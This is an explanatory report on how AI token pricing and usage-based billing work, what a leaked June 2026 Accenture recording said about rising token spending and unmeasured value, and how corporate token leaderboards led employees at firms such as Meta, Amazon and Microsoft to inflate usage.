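# The leaked Accenture recording of June 2026 and the problem of measuring whether AI at work pays

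## Tokens, AI bills and what "effective" means

Companies that use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, mostly buy access to large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. For some years they usually paid a fixed monthly fee for each employee. During 2026 several large suppliers began charging by how much their models read and wrote, so the bill depended on how employees used the tools. This gave finance departments a new reason to ask what the money was buying. In *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, the news site 404 Media reported on leaked audio in which the consulting firm Accenture described soaring spending on AI across the industry.

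### Tokens and their prices

A token is the unit of text or image data that a model reads or writes. In text it can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token, so a 750-word memo comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." through the program that did the splitting for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got nine tokens:

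Chuck | Mang | ione | plays | fl | ug | el | horn | .

Common words such as "plays" are single tokens, while the program breaks rarer words into pieces. Other models split text differently, so the same document can have different token counts and costs on two models with the same listed price.

Suppliers count input and output separately. Input is everything sent to the model, including the question, any attached documents, standing instructions and the conversation so far. Everything the model processes at one step is called its context. Output is everything the model generates, which can include text the user never sees, because many models produce lengthy reasoning before they answer. OpenAI bills this hidden reasoning as output, so a two-line reply may cost far more than its length suggests.

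An output token costs three to eight times as much as an input token, and most often five times, across the models from six developers in GitHub's price list, *How model pricing works*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of one of the strongest models on sale, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input that the supplier has already processed for an earlier request and stored costs $0.20 per million.

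The difference starts in the hardware. A model processes all its input in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy for a short time. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must again fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory, and this takes most of its time. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured the electricity that two small open models used on an Nvidia chip. With efficient serving software, one output token of the Llama model took roughly 750 to 850 times as much energy as one input token.

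No supplier's prices show a gap of that size. Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time. Commercial servers generate answers for many users together and fetch the weights once for the whole group, a saving that *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to filling many orders with a single warehouse trip. Prices also include whatever margin the supplier chooses. So although the five-to-one price ratio has a physical cause, it is a poor guide to what either kind of token costs to produce.

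### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. To fix a bug in a program, an agent might search for the relevant file, open it, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, without anyone typing in between. The bill grows with each step, because the files and error messages the agent reads add input tokens and the edits and commands it writes add output tokens.

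Indiana's state government has published rough estimates of the difference. The Indiana Office of Technology runs GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, for state agencies. *Copilot AI Credits*, the office's price guide for those agencies, assumes that a typical chat uses 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and that a typical agent session with file edits and commands uses 50,000 and 10,000. On Claude Fable 5, an earlier and slightly more expensive version of the Anthropic model above, the chat costs 7 cents and the session $1.00. The same session costs about one cent on GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model. These are planning figures, not measurements, and the guide gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for agent sessions.

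### Paying by the seat and paying by use

A seat licence costs a fixed amount per user per month, regardless of use. Under usage-based billing, the charge rises with the number of tokens consumed.

Suppose a firm pays $20 a month for each of its 1,000 staff to use AI. Its monthly bill is $20,000, however much they use it. The supplier then replaces the fee with a charge for tokens at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Over twenty working days a month, 900 light users each have five short chats a day, and 100 heavy users each run ten agent sessions a day. Using Indiana's token counts, a chat costs 5.6 cents and an agent session costs 80 cents.

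| | Seat licence | Usage-based billing |
|---|---|---|
| 900 light users, 100 chats each | $18,000 | $5,040 |
| 100 heavy users, 200 agent sessions each | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Monthly total | $20,000 | $21,040 |
| Monthly total if the heavy users double their sessions | $20,000 | $37,040 |

In the first month the firm would hardly notice the change. But a tenth of the staff now account for three quarters of the bill, and if they double their use, the total rises by $16,000 even with no new hires. IDC, a market research firm, contrasts predictable seat counts with unpredictable token counts in *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026), a piece for finance chiefs.

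Usage-based billing does not always cost more. If all 1,000 employees were light users, the firm would pay $5,600 and save most of its old bill. With seat licences, a customer can also pay for people who never open the tool. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* states that the company charges for every seat in a workspace, including unassigned ones. Metering shifts the risk of heavy use to the customer, whereas under a flat fee the supplier loses money on the busiest users.

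Many contracts now combine the two methods, with a seat fee that includes some usage and a charge for any usage beyond that. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* gives the example of a customer that pays $7,600 a month for 400 seats at $19 each and sets a $5,000 budget for extra usage. Its bill is capped at $12,600 only if an administrator has turned on the setting that stops usage at the limit, which is off by default.

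### Suppliers change their terms

GitHub switched Copilot to usage-based pricing on 1 June 2026. Until then, its plans had counted "premium requests". GitHub (2026) said in its announcement that a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of long sessions and called the old pricing model "no longer sustainable". Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, dates the announcement to 27 April, which gave customers about five weeks' notice.

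Seat prices stayed at $19 per user per month for the Business plan and $39 for Enterprise, but each seat now came with credits equal in value to its fee. All of a customer's users could share these credits, which were used up according to the tokens they consumed. When the credits ran out, the customer could pay for more at published rates or stop. Under the old plan, a user who ran out could continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub withdrew that option. It still didn't charge credits for simple code completion, the suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

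GitHub gave existing business customers larger allowances for June, July and August, at $30 a seat on the Business plan and $70 on Enterprise. A firm whose usage was above the permanent allowance but within the summer one would have faced its first extra charge in September, with no change in how its staff worked.

Anthropic went further with its large customers. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access and every token costs extra. Customers on older plans with an included allowance move to the new terms when they renew. Tarre's *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (2026) reported the change on 18 April. Makers of ordinary office software have followed. Nordqvist's *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (2026) reports that Atlassian, the maker of the project-tracking program Jira, set 3 December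 2026 as the start of billing for most of its new usage meters. According to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026), new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business licences sold through Microsoft's reseller programme have metering switched on by default from 1 December.

OpenAI has partly retreated from token-only pricing. In April it began selling seats for its coding agent, Codex, with no fixed fee and a charge only for tokens. It closed that offer to new seats on its Business plans on 24 June, according to an update to *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). OpenAI still sells Business customers flat-fee seats at $20 to $25 a month, or $100 to $125 for a version with higher limits, and publishes token rates for eligible Enterprise agreements.

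A few suppliers are trying to charge for results. One of Atlassian's new meters counts certain customer requests that an AI agent resolves without passing them to a person. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes software firms that base fees partly on whether the AI helps the customer's business. Such fees require buyer and seller to agree on what counts as help, which is much harder to measure than tokens.

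### Four questions about value

Someone who asks whether AI at work is effective may have any of these in mind:

- Do employees use the tool?
- Does it save time on a task?
- Does it improve a result the firm cares about, such as sales or the number of mistakes that reach customers?
- Is the improvement worth the full cost?

Usage logs are enough to show whether people use a tool, and a firm can find out about time by timing the task with and without it. Neither settles whether the tool is effective. Effectiveness is how far AI improves a result the firm cares about, compared with doing the work without it. Whether the improvement is worth having at the price is a matter of return on investment:

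return on investment = (money value of the improvement − all costs) ÷ all costs

The costs of using AI include seats, tokens, training, setup and the time staff spend checking its output. Deloitte's *AI tokenomics*, a guide for chief financial officers, advises firms to report their gains from AI net of token costs. That would be an improvement, but it leaves out staff time, which never appears on a supplier's invoice.

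A hypothetical insurer with fifty claims handlers buys an AI tool that drafts letters to policyholders. Forty-five of the handlers use it every day, and the time to write a letter falls from thirty minutes to twenty. A survey would show that the tool is popular and saves a third of the time on a common task. The insurer, however, wants to close more claims. It closed 4,000 in the month before the tool arrived and 4,080 in the month after, because most claims depend on a surveyor's report and simply wait longer for it when the letters are finished sooner. If each extra closed claim is worth $50 to the firm, the gain is $4,000 a month. Tokens, training and checking cost $8,000 a month, so the return is minus 50 per cent.

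The insurer might still benefit overall if it used the saved hours for other work or needed fewer handlers, but it would have to measure those results too.

The calculation still credits the tool with 80 extra claims by assuming that the department would otherwise have closed 4,000 again. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI, and the return depends on it even when the token bill and the number of closed claims stay the same. If two experienced handlers joined that month and the department would have reached 4,080 anyway, the tool added nothing and the firm lost the whole $8,000. If influenza kept several handlers at home and the department would have closed only 3,840 claims without the tool, the tool accounts for 240 claims worth $12,000, and the return is plus 50 per cent.

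So the counterfactual has to be estimated. Comparing one month with the month before is easy, but it mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. The insurer would do better to give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its handlers and compare the two halves over the same weeks, when new colleagues and influenza would tend to affect both alike.

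## What the leaked recording says and what it can show

On 24 June 2026, Joseph Cox of 404 Media reported on audio from a recent internal meeting at Accenture, a Dublin-based consulting firm whose services include advising other companies on adopting AI. Most of the remarks Cox quoted came from Justice Kwak, the firm's agentic AI strategy lead. Kwak and Eduardo Salamanca de Diego, a senior manager at Accenture's Center for Advanced AI, were presenting on "token ops", the management of token use and its cost. Stuart Henderson, the client group lead, interrupted them with a joke and a question.

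Cox has withheld the audio to protect his source. He said on the 404 Media podcast that the speakers discussed token spending both inside Accenture and at its clients, whom they did not name. Some remarks could refer to either.

### What Kwak told his colleagues

Kwak described a "rapid escalation" in spending on tokens. His remarks appear most fully in Tom's Hardware's *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs*, published the day after Cox's article. He attributed the increase to companies moving from simple chatbots to agents and automation, and then giving tools such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex to their whole workforce. That is plausible, because in Indiana's planning figures one agent session costs about fourteen times as much as a chat on the same model. Kwak also said that spending was growing "exponentially" as more people took up AI. He gave no figures in the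 published remarks, so he may have meant only that spending was rising fast.

AI was becoming "material to the cost structure", he said, while spending on it was becoming "very unpredictable". A finance department can absorb surprises in a small bill, but when a large bill is unpredictable, it has to hold money in reserve or risk overrunning its budget. This is a nuisance even when the AI is worth what it costs, so trouble forecasting the spending does not by itself show that the AI is poor value.

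Kwak also said that senior leaders, especially the chiefs of finance, operations and information technology, were "still asking the question of whether they're getting value" from the spending. His phrase "we're spending on" suggests that he meant Accenture's own executives, though he may have meant clients too. He was reporting their doubts, and did not say that they had looked for benefits and found none.

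Such doubts were already public in September 2025, when Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, acknowledged on a call with analysts that the value companies got from AI had reportedly been "underwhelming for many". *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also reported her explanation that clients who saw no return were often trying to fit AI into the way they already worked.

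Kwak described a different obstacle. According to 404 Media, he said companies could see their total AI bill but could not connect token spending to the results of the projects that had used the tokens. They lacked attribution, which means linking each piece of AI spending to the team, task and result it served. The firm with 1,000 staff in the earlier example knows it owes $21,040 for the month, but without attribution it cannot tell whether the heavy users' $16,000 went on a product launch or on reformatting old reports. Even with attribution, the firm would need to estimate what would have happened without AI before it could work out its return.

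Kwak also complained that "controls are just arriving too late". He meant measures such as budgets and usage tiers, which might have stopped people from running up large bills. Accenture had urged companies to adopt AI as quickly as possible, and now that they were using it widely, he saw an opportunity for the firm to help them "really think about token economics". He predicted that every enterprise enthusiastic about AI would face the problem sooner or later.

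He told the meeting that Accenture planned to launch a product called Token IQ. It is unclear from the published remarks what it would do. Tom's Hardware described it as a tool for advising clients, while Sam Cole of 404 Media guessed on the podcast that it would restrict employees' token use. The token-management service that Accenture (2026) launched on 29 July had a different name, Accenture Tokenomics.

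### PDFs, Markdown and the "non-engineers"

The exchange that attracted most attention came as Kwak was getting ready to present the slides. Henderson said he hoped Kwak hadn't just converted a PDF into images and then into Markdown files. Markdown is a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and bold type with characters such as # and *. Henderson said he was learning that this conversion was "one of the big token chewers", and asked whether that was right. Kwak replied that Accenture's own data showed it was. Cox's account of the exchange reached a wider audience in August through *Maybe ‘Steal Underpants by Blowing a Fortune on AI Tokens’* (2026), a post on Daring Fireball, the blog of Markdown's creator, John Gruber.

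Cox summarised the task differently, writing at the start of his article that staff were converting PDFs into presentation slides, and he repeated this on the podcast. He may have been drawing on audio that he did not quote. But slides are usually a finished product, whereas people often convert documents to Markdown so that a language model can read them more easily. Converting contracts once so that an agent can search them many times might even save tokens overall.

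The conversion itself is expensive because the model must read every page and then write out the whole document. Gizmodo's *The Token Belt-Tightening Is Coming for PDFs* points out that reading a PDF can mean interpreting layout, images and charts as well as text. A fifty-page report with 500 words on each page comes to about 33,000 output tokens. These would cost $1.33 on Claude Fable 5.2, as much as two dozen short chats, and the input would be extra.

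Whether that is a waste depends on the alternative. The $1.33 is a bargain if an employee would otherwise spend an afternoon retyping the report, but it is wasted if ordinary conversion software could have extracted the text, as it can from many PDFs. Accenture's token data would look the same in both cases.

Kwak then made the broader claim, based on "some of the data internally at least", that engineers were not driving Accenture's token consumption and that "a lot of the non-engineers" were. Cox concluded that the recording undercut the popular idea that highly productive programmers were behind the AI boom. Partial data from one consulting firm is weak support for that conclusion, and Cox added on the podcast that companies were also using AI to write a great deal of code.

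It is also unclear what "driving" meant. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who each use 10 million tokens a month and 900 other employees who each use 2 million. The non-engineers use 64 per cent of the tokens, yet the average engineer uses five times as much as the average non-engineer. Kwak's description would fit this firm, but it would fit equally well if a few non-engineers were running enormous jobs, and the two situations would need different remedies. In July Accenture's chief AI and data officer, Lan Guan, described an internal analysis of one AI tool in which 19 per cent of users accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the spending. *CFOs are hitting a 'cost wall' on AI* (Estrada, 2026) does not break those users down by job.

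### What the headlines added

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that the audio "suggests no one is sure how to measure AI effectiveness". Neither Kwak nor Henderson says this in the published remarks. Jon Martindale, who wrote the article, inferred it from the executives' doubts and the lack of a link between tokens and results. Later in the article, he called measuring the return "all but impossible".

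Kwak described something that companies could not yet see, which is a weaker claim than Martindale's. Their software may not record which project a request belongs to, in which case better record-keeping would help. Or they may have the records but never have compared similar work done with and without AI. Martindale's conclusion would follow only if companies had tried such methods and failed, and the published remarks include nothing about that.

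Martindale also suggested that the era of tokenmaxxing might be over. Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible, to show enthusiasm for AI or to meet a usage target. He had other evidence, including spending caps at Uber, but the recording itself gives his suggestion little support. Kwak was describing consumption that was still rising, though executives may have stopped being willing to pay for it without asking questions.

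ITPro's *‘What we’re seeing right now is just rapid escalation’* made a stronger claim in its headline, that Accenture had told staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks, and cited only 404 Media's reporting. Nothing in the published audio supports this. Henderson joked about PDFs, and Kwak answered with an observation about the data. Cox wrote that Accenture was "trying to figure out how to stop" non-technical workers from wasting tokens, which suggests the firm had not yet settled on a rule.

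On the podcast, Cox said that the speakers discussed budgets and user controls as ways to reduce spending. He did not mention any order to Accenture's staff, although in the same episode he described emails in which the bank Citi asked its employees to choose models suited to the task. Accenture may have issued such an instruction elsewhere, or in a passage he did not quote. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the company did limit what employees could spend each month, but only in October, nearly four months later.

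Gizmodo changed Kwak's claim about non-engineers. It reported that tasks such as turning PDFs into slides were starting to use more tokens than the work of technical staff. Kwak had compared the token use of two groups of employees. He mentioned converting PDFs as one of the things non-engineers did, but did not say how much of their token use came from it.

### Accenture's rule on AI use and promotion

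Accenture had spent the previous year pressing its own employees to use AI. In September 2025 it announced a six-month restructuring programme with charges of up to $865 million, including the cost of disposing of two businesses it had acquired. Lichtenberg reported that the firm intended to retrain staff and to dismiss people quickly where retraining was "not a viable path". Sweet expected to save more than $1 billion, which Accenture would reinvest, and said that its workforce should still grow in 2026.

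In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that promotion at Accenture would depend on AI use, citing an internal email and people familiar with the matter. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Accenture had told associate directors and senior managers that they would need "regular adoption" of AI to reach leadership positions. That month it began collecting the weekly log-ins of some senior employees, and it said that use of its key tools would be a "visible input" to that summer's promotion decisions. The policy did not cover staff in 12 European countries, the division that handles US federal contracts or certain joint ventures.

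Two of the people who spoke to the newspaper described some of the tools as "broken slop generators". One, whom the policy did not directly affect, said they would "quit immediately" if it did. Accenture did not address the complaint in its published reply. It said that it wanted to be its clients' preferred partner for "reinvention" and an "AI-enabled" place to work, and that this required adopting the latest technology. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that a spokesperson repeated the point to Fortune.

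Sweet defended the rule the following month on the podcast Rapid Response, where she compared it with expecting employees to use a computer. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things’*, quotes her as saying that Accenture had spent three years getting staff used to the technology and making it easier to use before tying promotion to its use.

Accenture collected log-ins, according to the Financial Times. A manager who opened a tool every Monday to ask one question would have looked much the same in that record as one who ran agents all week. Counting log-ins gives employees no reason to use more tokens once they have logged in, although ITPro wrote that the monitoring had prompted them to tokenmaxx. The Financial Times gave AI Refinery and SynOps, two of Accenture's own products, as examples of the tools, whereas Kwak spoke of Copilot, Claude Code and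 Codex. The policy may still have added to the bill by bringing in reluctant users, but no published figure shows by how much.

The summer promotion round fell at about the same time as Kwak's presentation, so Accenture may have been rewarding managers for opening AI tools while his team looked for ways to reduce spending on them. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media said on the podcast that employees at companies like Accenture were getting "very mixed messages". Tom's Hardware expected Accenture to abandon the promotion rule, but neither Kwak nor Henderson mentions the rule in the published remarks.

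Investors were also putting pressure on the firm. On 18 June, six days before Cox's article, Accenture's shares fell as much as 20 per cent in early trading, their worst one-day drop on record according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Forecast Sends Stock Tumbling a Record 20%* (2026). They closed down 18 per cent at $128.46, a level last seen in 2016. Quartz (2026) reported that the firm had cut its forecast for annual revenue growth from 3–5 per cent to 3–4 per cent and blamed weak business with the US federal government. New bookings for the quarter had fallen 2 per cent.

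Reporters disagreed about what had frightened investors most. Rooprai's Reuters report, *Accenture forecast takes hit from Iran war, shares tumble over 17%*, stressed the war, which had cost the firm's Middle East business $400 million in the quarter. Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*, put more weight on the fear that AI would replace consultants. Neither attributed the fall in the share price to Accenture's own token bill. The fall is relevant to the recording because a consulting firm with shrinking bookings had a strong incentive to find a new service to sell.

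### How far to trust the recording

Accenture planned to sell a remedy, Token IQ, for the problem Kwak was describing. When he told colleagues that every enterprise keen on AI would face this problem, he was also describing the product's market. Because the meeting was private, he had less need to protect Accenture's reputation than at a press conference. But people exaggerate in internal presentations too, particularly when they want senior colleagues to support a new product.

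His less flattering remarks are easier to believe. Accenture had been urging companies to adopt AI quickly, so it was awkward to admit that finance chiefs still wanted to know what the spending had achieved. It was also awkward to admit that controls had come too late, but that remark is less convincing because Accenture was about to sell such controls and benefited from saying so. Cox called it "incredibly convenient" for a consulting giant to be able to offer to fix a problem it had encouraged.

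The public also has only the excerpts that Cox selected. He said on the podcast that he had left out much of the discussion of budgets and user controls because he thought the detail would not interest his audience. That was reasonable for a news story, but it means the excerpts favor striking remarks over practical ones. If someone in the meeting explained how Accenture measured a project's results, the public would not know. The data behind the claims about PDFs and non-engineers are unpublished, and Accenture did not respond to ITPro's request for comment before ITPro published its article.

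In late July Guan made much the same complaint on the record. She told Estrada that many finance chiefs at large companies received the bill without knowing who was using the tokens or which product used the most, and felt they were "walking in the dark". Her account makes it unlikely that Cox misrepresented Kwak on this point, but it is not independent confirmation, because she works for the same firm and was speaking as it launched Accenture Tokenomics.

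## Token counts as a measure of performance

Guan's finance chiefs could not see who was using the tokens, but at several large technology companies any employee could, because the company or a member of staff had posted a ranking of users. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had one in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had them too. The people who built the rankings mostly wanted to encourage colleagues to try AI. At Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, some employees learned to raise their token counts without doing more useful work, which is how tokenmaxxing became notorious.

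### Shopify's spending leaderboard

In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone". He also announced that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews (memo excerpted in Willison, 2025).

Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, kept a leaderboard of the employees who spent the most on extra tokens for Cursor, a coding tool. He called it "a cool proxy for value" in *From Memo to Movement*, an account by the venture capital firm First Round of how Shopify acted on the memo. A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for what one wants to know. Shopify set no quota, and Thawar said he did not want people to "gamify it with scripts".

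Thawar used the ranking mainly as a list of people to talk to. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, that Thawar asked the top spenders what they were doing with their tokens, so anyone using them for show risked an awkward conversation. Shopify also installed "circuit breakers" that cut off a person's access when their spending jumped within a day. Employees who had meant to spend that much could restore their access. The breakers caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems. Thawar eventually found a person's price per token more interesting than their total. People whose tokens were unusually expensive, perhaps because they used the strongest models, often turned out to be doing in-depth work.

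Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that staff would stop competing to top it. Orosz wrote that the original had "worked well", but Podcast Digest's *Tobi Lütke*, a summary of a 2026 interview, quotes Lütke as saying that it "led to immediate really bad effects" before Shopify removed it. The summary does not describe those effects. Both men said that the internal wiki still displayed each employee's token use.

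### Claudeonomics at Meta

A Meta employee built a dashboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude, on the company intranet. It added up the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user 281 billion. The top user therefore averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second, which one person could reach only by running many agents at once.

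Nobody outside Meta knows what these tokens cost. Orosz estimated $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or more than $100 million after the discount that a customer of Meta's size would get. His first figure works out to about $15 per million tokens, but the price depends on the type of token. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 60 trillion tokens would cost $12 million if they were all stored input and $2.4 billion if they were all output, yet they would count the same in a ranking by total tokens. A large share was probably stored input, because agents reread much of their context at every step.

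No published report links a place on the board to pay. But Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company introduced a review system with very large bonuses for top performers. An ambitious employee might well have thought a high rank would help.

Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many developers were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens to achieve little or nothing. They said that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt records. One engineer mentioned outages that seemed to come from careless AI-written code. Another suspected that Meta simply wanted more AI use, because records of engineers working with agents could help train its next coding model. If so, some of the tokens that engineers considered wasted were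 useful to Meta.

The board closed two days after The Information reported on it in April. According to the closing notice, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked, while Orosz wrote that Meta had shut it down after a backlash on social media.

### Disney's streaks

Disney's "AI Adoption Dashboard" counted active users, requests and tokens. WDWNT's *One Disney Employee Used AI Chatbot 51,000 Times a Day* (2026) relays a Business Insider report based on screenshots covering about 4,800 product and technology staff over nine working days in April. Users unlocked milestones and streaks, some for using the tools on consecutive days.

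Token counts and request counts can rank the same users differently. One heavy user made about 460,600 requests to Claude and used 234.2 million tokens, or roughly 500 per request. Another, according to Disney Food Blog (2026), used 287.1 million Cursor tokens in about 2,800 requests, or more than 100,000 per request. The first employee made over 160 times as many requests, but the second would rank higher on a token leaderboard.

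Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. The totals index.vn gives for Disney come to about 380,000 tokens per person per working day, while Meta's come to about 24 million per employee per day, even with weekends included. Meta's staff were surely not doing sixty times as much work. They may have been running more agents, and the two dashboards may also have counted stored input differently.

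Disney said that the dashboard was meant to support efficient adoption and that the company did not want to reward high consumption. But Newsquawk's *Disney (DIS) is encouraging tech staff to adopt AI tools* reports that managers checked in with employees who used AI little, and that staff felt informal pressure to use more. In June Andre Rohe, who runs product engineering, told a meeting that he did not want tokenmaxxing. One engineer understood from this that the company tracked tokens to find inefficient use, according to *Disney Wants Tech Staffers to Move Fast With AI Without ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). Disney does not seem to have closed the dashboard.

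### Amazon's leaderboards

Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were raising their totals with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon had told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, but several did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one said. By then Amazon had ended the public contest by restricting each person's figures to that person and their managers, but this did not address employees' worries about their managers.

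A separate board, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's coding platform. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, a group of employees had built the board, and Amazon called it a trial version that the company had never approved. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it generally tracked token use to understand costs and discouraged using it to measure developers' productivity.

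Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May. Its announcement said that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, 404 Media reported, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted cheating. One had cheated after a manager complained that they were not using AI enough, and Mediaweek reported that the complaint came in a performance review. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the board had begun with "good intentions" but had created extra costs, an explanation closer to the employees' than to the announcement's. He added: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes both remarks from the Financial Times.

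### Why the count stopped working

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Roytburg (2026) applies the law to Amazon in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

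As long as nobody cares about token counts, a person with a high count has usually found something for AI to do. Once a high count brings status, or a low one brings a visit from a manager, people have another reason to use tokens, and the count doesn't show which reason led to the use. The reward need not be formal. Accenture tied promotion to log-ins, but there are no published reports of Shopify, Meta, Disney or Amazon tying pay to token totals.

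Fear of a low score can be enough to make employees use AI wastefully. An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own token leaderboard, told Orosz that they did not care about reaching the top but did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long. They had it build prototypes of features they never meant to work on, and gave it jobs they could have done faster by hand.

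Salesforce, a business software company, came closer to setting a quota. An article on its engineering site had listed token volume per user among the department's measures of the impact of AI tools. An engineer there told Orosz about a screen widget that showed an expected minimum spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A second tool let employees look up what any colleague had spent, and many developers aimed for slightly above the average, which would keep rising if everyone did the same.

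Two economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, had analysed this kind of problem in 1991. In their model an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The employee will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, but more effort on one task can make effort on another harder. With one counted and one uncounted task, the best bonus for the counted task has the same sign as

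B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the counted task, B₂ is the value of a little more on the uncounted task, and k is the amount of uncounted effort that each extra unit of counted effort displaces. If the result is zero, the employer should pay a plain salary. If it is negative, the employer should charge for the counted activity. An employer who looks only at B₁ will set the bonus too high whenever the uncounted task is valuable and the counted task draws effort away from it.

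Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week. Each hour she spends with AI agents uses a million tokens. She spends the remaining hours on design and checking code, which nobody counts. Some help from agents makes her more productive, but too much leaves her no time to check what they write. She takes pride in her work, and that pride is worth five cents to her for every dollar of useful output. The firm then offers her a bonus of $10 per million tokens.

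| Hours with agents | Useful output | Value to her of doing good work | Token bonus | Her total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $250 | $100 | $350 |
| 20 | $4,000 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 30 | $1,000 | $50 | $300 | $350 |

Without the bonus she chooses ten hours, which is also best for the firm, but with it she chooses twenty. Her token count doubles, her useful output falls by a fifth, and the firm pays for both the bonus and the extra tokens. Before counting the price of tokens, the best bonus is zero, because at ten hours a little more time with agents adds as much as the lost checking time takes away, so B₁ equals B₂, and each hour with agents displaces one hour of checking, so k is 1. Once the firm counts that price, the best bonus is slightly negative.

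Someone who leaves an agent running on a pointless task all night gives up almost no working time, so k is close to zero. But B₁ is negative, because the firm pays for tokens that achieve nothing. The loss is mainly the cost of the tokens, whereas the Microsoft engineer also wasted working hours.

### How much of the use was waste

The reports leave no serious doubt that gaming occurred. Employees at Amazon and Microsoft described doing it themselves, and Treadwell complained about the cost. It is less clear how much of total token use came from gaming. Orosz wrote that Meta's bill came "in large part" from senseless tokenmaxxing, but he had spoken to only a few engineers there, and people annoyed by waste have more reason to talk to a journalist than people using an agent to finish their work.

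The most striking individual figures do not show whether the usage was wasteful either. Even if Meta's top user had wasted every token, that would be less than half of one per cent of the company's total. The Disney employee who made 51,000 requests a day may have been running a useful automated process. Disney Food Blog thought that agents probably explained the volume, but a count of requests does not show what the agents were for.

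Meta's engineers could open one another's prompt records, so the company could have drawn a few hundred sessions at random and asked reviewers which ones served a real task. None of the four companies has published such a review.

### The case for counting use

A tool cannot help if nobody opens it, and a manager can see this from a very low token count early in a roll-out but not from any measure of output. Conaway (2026) accepts this point in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article mostly critical of leaderboards. Conaway writes for DORA, a research group at Google that studies how software teams perform. In DORA's research, about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all, and some of them may never have tried the tools properly. If the programmer in the table were avoiding agents out of habit, pushing her from zero hours to ten would be worth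 $1,000 a week to her firm, but the same push would do harm if she were already at ten.

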